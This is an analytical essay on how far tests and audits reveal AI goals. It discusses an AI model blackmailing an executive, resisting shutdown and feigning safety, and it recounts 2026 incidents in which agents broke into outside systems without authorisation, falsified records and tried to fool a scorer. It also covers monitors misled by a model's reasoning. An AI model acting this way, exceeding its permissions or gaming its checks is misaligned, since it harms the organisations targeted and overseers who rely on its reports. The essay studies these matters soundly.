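In the 2025 blackmail study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was in a test. This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. But Gemini's reasoning in the maths test suggests that tests can also make models look less safe, since Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown because it took the notice for a puzzle. Unless we know which effect is stronger in a given test, we can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate up or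 down.

In the laboratory simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is not a meaningful difference with so few runs. Lynch and colleagues still find it striking that the model that hid its interference most often also wrote most often that it might be in a test.

Models seem less likely to suspect a test when the task is dull. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear cases of suspicion in 1,680 runs, and in ten of them the model didn't take the shortcut. *AutoHoney* goes further by placing opportunities for misbehaviour inside real software projects, where less of the setting looks staged. But researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and a model could respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

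Summerfield and colleagues think claims about evaluation awareness can also be overstated. One study found that models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test or from ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This is a good objection to the study's wording, but it is weaker against the blackmail result, where the model was judging its own situation and its behaviour varied with its conclusion.

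### Searching for a goal that someone planted

Shutdown tests record behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different goals. To find out whether anyone can identify a model's goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, for a study called *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective was to do whatever reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, score highly. They first trained the model on invented documents describing many flaws in these programs, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws and not to admit this when asked. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which is good evidence that it had learned the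 general objective and not just separate habits such as adding chocolate.

Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then had three days to look for it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they had planted the goal themselves. If a team examines an ordinary model and reports that it secretly wants to please its graders, or that it has no hidden goal, there is nothing to compare the report with. The study also gives the company a practical reason to ask for more than customer access to its billing assistant, although only one team worked with only that access, and its failure could have been bad luck.

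The same methods might do worse on a goal that nobody planted. The invented documents were in the training data and described the flaws that the model exploited, so a team that found them had most of the answer. If a goal arose by accident, like the shield-collecting in the game with monsters, there would probably be no such documents to find. The planted goal could also be summed up in a sentence because people had designed it. An ordinary model might have several vague, conflicting tendencies, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal, and then it isn't clear what a correct answer would be.

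The model the teams audited also did have a hidden goal to find. Auditors who expect a hidden goal may see one in a harmless model, and an experiment on a single model with a known goal can't show how often that happens. To measure this, researchers would have to include models with no planted goal and count the false alarms.

The company could do this on a small scale by training one copy of the billing assistant to keep itself running, leaving a second copy unchanged, and asking its auditors which is which. If they can't tell, their report that the installed assistant has no such goal is very weak evidence. If they can, the report is stronger evidence, but mainly about goals that resemble the planted one.

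## From observed systems to more advanced ones

Auditors who look for a planted goal can check afterwards whether they were right. Investigators had a harder job in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without permission, because there was no planted goal to check their conclusions against. These incidents give some idea of how accurate the early predictions about AI have been. They also show how hard it is to work out what goal a system was pursuing, even when its written reasoning is available.

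### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although their instructions didn't authorise it. OpenAI's first explanation, according to The Decoder, was that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

Three outside researchers gave a somewhat different account in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Many of the agents had exercises that couldn't be solved in the intended way. Within hours they had found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed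 the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

Most of the evidence about motives is the reasoning that agents write before they act. The researchers had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tag every motive it found.

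| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
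| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also tagged each agent with a main motive. For about 60 it was the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want old records for something other than copying a solution. They didn't have time to check the tags carefully. OpenAI's first explanation was probably too simple, but it seems to have had some basis, given 89 of the 100 tags.

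There is also a little evidence from behaviour. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own exercise. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

"Pass the exercise" therefore works well as a predictive goal for these agents, but it is much less certain that they had such a goal internally. The researchers couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so they couldn't test how changing its instructions affected its behaviour. They had six days on site and more than a thousand records, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind some of the agents, and it often adopted the point of view of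 the agent it was reading about. Roughly 7% of the records contained small passages that agents had falsified. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The researchers have stronger evidence about what the agents knew. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, as in "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

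### Agents that gave up their own runs

The same records contain evidence about shutdown, and some of the agents didn't act much like Russell's coffee robot. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempt or end their run for good, in order to learn about the scorer or the exercise. One that had a lot of time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

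This fits the inequality for the billing assistant, $(r-c)V > w$. An agent that thinks the scorer has already disqualified it gains almost nothing by carrying on, so $r$ and $c$ are nearly equal. Agents with more to lose were sometimes more careful. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment dropped its own ambitious version because it thought the risk to its exercise outweighed the benefit.

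The inequality doesn't explain why agents helped others. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might be the reason, but nobody looked into it. Another agent hesitated before a sacrifice and wrote that its gut was against it, then apparently went ahead. An AI model found most of these examples, so they show that agents sometimes gave up their runs but not how often. Still, they count against the idea that any agent capable enough to break into a company will try to keep itself running.

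### When a company took its model's word

Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a setup error gave them one. Anthropic first said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment published in September, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

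Anthropic changed its view after experiments that didn't rely on the model's own account. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from points partway through the recorded task and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the original evidence without the task history, the copies were much more likely to say that the system was real. So the model could read the evidence correctly but tended not to during the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

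Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Both models had attacked a real organisation while trying to finish an exercise, and an observer who knew only that would have expected them to respond alike to a warning. In another incident, which Anthropic hasn't yet studied in the same depth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

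Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises, and no single cause in their training for what they did. The models' internal activity provided only weak evidence that what they wrote didn't match their internal state. The editing experiments were more useful. They don't reveal a goal directly, but researchers can use them to find out which changes in the evidence would have stopped the model, without having to determine what it believed.

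### Which early predictions came true

The early predictions about AI have a mixed record.

| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems will exploit a flawed measure of success | Held many times, in games and in real incidents |
| Systems will collect access and resources as a means to other things | Held in July, when 66 of 100 agents gave this as a motive |
| A system with a task will resist shutdown | Held in some staged tests, often where instructions were missing or unclear |
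| A clever machine will misread a plain request | Mostly wrong for language models |
| Better reasoners will be single-minded maximisers | Wrong so far, and untested for much more advanced systems |

The fourth row is open to argument. In one old example, a machine told to maximise human pleasure connects everybody to a dopamine drip. People who retell the story often don't say whether the machine misunderstands the request or understands it and doesn't care. A current chatbot would know that nobody asking for happiness meant this, which counts against the first reading. Defenders of the example reply that the second was intended. The July agents give this reading a little support, because they knew what they had permission to do and mostly ignored it. The two readings lead to different predictions, and only the second's have held up well.

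The fifth row is also less clear than it looks. AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025 that, under the classic arguments, better reasoning should have led to more maximising, and that it hadn't. But the July agents had the right answers within hours, and hundreds of them then spent days trying to make sure they would pass. That is a bit like the paperclip machine that never stops checking its count. The resemblance is limited, though, because a true maximiser would do anything that improved its odds of passing. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed.

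Some predictions were more specific. In the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra wrote that a trained model might edit the logs of its actions before people graded them. She called this more speculative than subtler kinds of manipulation. Four years later, as one of the July investigators, she read records in which agents had practised falsifying entries to try to fool a scorer. Her prediction deserves more credit than a general warning that AI will misbehave, because it could easily have turned out wrong.

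### Counting the misses as well

It is easy to make either side look prophetic by listing only its successes. A success also counts for little if the rival view predicted the same thing. Let $A$ be the view that advanced systems tend to become single-minded maximisers. Let $B$ be the view that they are fallible software which picks up bad habits from bad scoring. After some observation $E$, the odds between the two views are

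$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the chance of seeing systems exploit flawed scoring is 95% under $A$ and 90% under $B$. The last fraction is then about 1.06, so the observation barely changes the odds, however dramatic it was. The agents that gave up their runs are more informative, because a maximiser that still had any chance of passing wouldn't give up its run for strangers.

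The incidents include only cases where the behavior occurred, so they don't show how common it is. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found four incidents of that severity. The ratio of those numbers doesn't measure the risk, because in most of the records the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many runs included such an opportunity, and nobody has published that figure.

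People have made confident predictions about AI since the 1950s, and in 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an assessment of some famous ones. They found that experts were generally overconfident. Forecasts tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were made, and experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's. The assessment also covered the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Kurzweil had rated 86% of them correct, but volunteers judged only a little over 40% true or mostly true. The three also examined Omohundro's paper on AI drives, whose claims had hardly any evidence for or against them in 2014.

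That assessment is old, and a poor record on dates is weak evidence about an argument that includes no date. But the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' is a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves. A fair count would also include the reassuring predictions. Critics of the pessimists used to suggest keeping an advanced system in a sealed environment until it had proved safe, but in 2026 the agents got out of environments that were supposed to be sealed.

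### Three guides to systems that don't exist yet

Even an accurate score for past predictions covers only systems that have already been built. In a 2022 essay series, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked how to forecast later systems, given that enlarging a model often produces abilities nobody designed. He recommended three guides, which he called anchors.

Current systems are the obvious guide to future AI, but they can't show abilities that have yet to appear. Humans are another guide because they can already do things that AI systems may learn to do, such as planning far ahead, but people who rely on this comparison tend to assume that AI will be like us in other ways too. Steinhardt's third guide is the thought experiment of an ideal optimiser that does whatever would best achieve its objective. He valued it because it often contradicts the other two. However, it ignores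 most of what is known about neural networks, including that they often generalise in natural ways and that researchers can look inside them. He thought people who rely on it too heavily make loose predictions and are too pessimistic.

The three guides give different forecasts for the billing assistant. Judging by current models, its response depends a lot on whether the company told it that a request to stop takes priority. Most human employees would complain but hand over their notes, although AI Frontiers argues that a resemblance to humans should not reassure us much, because people competing for scarce resources have often been very dangerous to one another. An ideal optimiser would resist whenever doing so made it more likely to finish the project.

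None of the three approaches would have predicted the July incident on its own. The thought experiment accounts well for the search for a way around the scorer but poorly for the agents that helped strangers. The human comparison explains the helping better, and one agent's reason for carrying on, "task impossible, peers doing it", is one a junior trader might have given. But the agents learned to write from people, so the reasons they give may sound more human than the actual causes of their behavior.

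The guides also overlap, which can be easy to forget when using Steinhardt's scheme. Current models are trained on human writing, including stories about ideal optimisers, and humans invent the thought experiments. Agreement among all three guides is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Learning about humans from mice

Cotra gives current systems less weight than most researchers do. In her analogy, aliens with little technology learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and they want to know whether the humans will conquer them. Experiments on mice wouldn't help them much, and they would probably do better to reason from what they already believe.

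She calls the analogy deliberately over-extreme, and thinks experiments on AI models are considerably more informative than the aliens' experiments on mice. But her bar is still high. Suppose researchers show that a model can recognise red, then reward it in training for approaching red objects. Before observing its behaviour, they correctly predict that it will approach purple objects instead, because of some known bias in how training works. Many results like this, across different areas, would change her mind a good deal.

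Cotra makes this odd request because she expects a capable model to play what she calls the training game, which means doing whatever gets a high reward, including deceiving its graders when that raises its score. In her view, training that reliably produced the highest-scoring behaviour would produce such a model, so the hopeful view amounts to a claim that training falls short in some particular way. She wants to see people predict such shortfalls correctly. Observing good behaviour alone wouldn't help, since a model that plays the game also behaves well when its graders are watching.

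One of Cotra's reasons for doubting experiments has since weakened. In 2022 she wrote that models lacked the creativity and awareness of their own situation to play the training game. The July agents reasoned at length about who would read their records and what that reader would look for. By Cotra's reasoning, tests on such agents should be more informative than tests on 2022 models.

The opposing view is that AI will advance gradually, without a sudden jump from mouse to human. Developers release new models often and train them in broadly similar ways, so researchers can test each generation before a much more powerful one arrives. After the 2026 incidents, for example, researchers could test newer models for behavior seen in an earlier one. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so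 in roughly 30%. The newer models took the action only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means.

However, steady growth in ability can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the billing assistant's chance of finishing the project by resisting, $r$, rises by 0.1 with each version. If $V = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$ in the inequality, the assistant resists only if $r$ is above 0.6.

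| Version | $r$ | Gain from resisting, $r-c$ | Resists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |

The first four versions never resist shutdown, and the fifth always does. Real models are less consistent, so a version near the threshold would probably resist occasionally, which would give testers some warning. Testers could also look for the threshold early by giving version 2 an unusually easy way to resist, which would raise its $r$ to 0.7. This works only if $w$ stays the same across versions, and a change in training could alter it.

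Gradual change also helps only if people have time to learn from it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, by the time a six-month safety study of the newest model ended, scores would have risen as much as they previously did in nearly a year.

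Much of the evidence also stays inside the companies. The investigation behind that figure was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. So the case for gradual learning may be stronger for a company's own staff than for outsiders.

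### If a system might feign good behaviour

Even years of evidence can mislead if the system being tested is pretending. Bostrom calls this possibility the treacherous turn. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would realize that it should behave well until people could no longer stop it. It might also hide its abilities by deliberately failing some of the harder tests.

Danaher's 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares Bostrom's reasoning with a reply to an argument against God's existence. Suppose a deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody around. The suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed such suffering, so that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the inference that the suffering is probably pointless because it seems so. They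 say humans know too little about the possible goods to draw that conclusion. Danaher thinks Bostrom and the sceptical theists both appeal to a mind far greater than ours to block an inference from how things seem to how they are.

The move creates a problem in theology. Someone who finds a small child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding, should obviously help. But critics say that if any suffering might serve a good beyond human understanding, a sceptical theist has no idea whether helping would make things better or worse.

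Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, confined to AI. If a system can hide its abilities as well as its aims, then perhaps a dangerous one already exists, and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson could be one. He sees two ways to respond. One is to call this absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the idea, much as people go on expecting the sun to rise although, as David Hume argued, past sunrises don't prove that it will. The other is to accept the idea, become far more alarmed than Bostrom is, and stop all AI research. Even apparent benefits wouldn't be a reason to continue, because nobody could tell whether they were part of a system's longer plan. Danaher doesn't choose. He says people in the debate have to settle how likely a scenario must be before they take it seriously.

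The comparison with Hume seems unfair to Bostrom. An unfriendly system would have a reason to pass its tests, whereas the sun has no motive for rising. Bostrom's doubt resembles the reasonable habit of discounting a politician's good manners during a campaign. It concerns one kind of evidence from one kind of source, and doesn't have to extend to other evidence.

### Which evidence could still count

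It also isn't true that passing a test tells us nothing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its system is safe, a 30% chance that it is unsafe and makes no effort to hide this, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe and feigning. A safe system always passes the test, and so does a feigning one. An openly unsafe system passes 10% of the time. If the system passes, the probabilities become:

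| Kind of system | Before the test | After it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 82% |
| Openly unsafe | 30% | 4% |
| Feigning | 10% | 14% |

The chance that the system is unsafe has fallen from 40% to about 18%, which is reassuring. But the chance that it is feigning has gone up, and Bostrom is right that more tests of the same kind can't bring it back down. A company that started out thinking feigning was the main danger would get very little reassurance from the test.

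To learn more, the company needs evidence that a feigning system could not easily control, and one source is systems too weak to feign. A system can feign only if it can recognise that it is being tested, understand what the testers want to see, and keep up the pretence without mistakes. Watson had none of these abilities, and its engineers could know this from how they had built it, so the possibility of a treacherous turn gives no reason to suspect that Watson was feigning.

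More capable systems might conceal that they had acquired these abilities, but they would probably be bad at it to begin with. If a system gives itself away in 1% of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through 500 of them is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Bostrom replies that there might be only a brief moment between when a system first thinks of deceiving people and when it hides that thought. The tests also may not be independent, since a system that fools one may fool similar ones. Early versions are therefore valuable, because people can test them before any system is good at hiding such thoughts, and it would be a mistake to test only the newest model.

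Internal measurements are another source of evidence. Bostrom expects a clever system to realise that people may be monitoring its workings and to adjust its thinking accordingly. This is harder than behaving well, because the system would have to know roughly what researchers measure and be able to change those internal states without spoiling its own plans. So there might be a long period in which systems can fake good behaviour but not good internal readings. Nobody knows how long it would last, and current methods are weak, as Anthropic's results show.

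Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors that check this reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The model may not have been trying to fool anyone, since an explanation that misleads the model itself can also mislead its monitor.

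Experiments like Anthropic's are more promising, since researchers can restart a model from the same point many times and change one detail each time. A model that is pretending has to respond to every version as an honest one would, without knowing what is in the other versions. Developers can also examine earlier, less powerful versions of an AI system. Sceptical theists can do neither with God. Danaher notes that God is supposed to have made everything, so the whole world is evidence of God's intentions, whereas we observe an AI only in a contrived, confined setting. This comparison underrates the evidence available to the AI's developers, who have its training data, its earlier versions and as many copies as they can run.

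These methods get weaker as systems become more capable, and a system far more capable than its testers might see through all of them. But the 2026 incidents weren't treacherous turns. The July agents often tried to get past automatic checks but only rarely wrote about hiding from people, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The firm with the billing assistant could easily make a similar mistake, for example by staging fifty shutdowns in which someone else could still finish the project and none in which nobody could.
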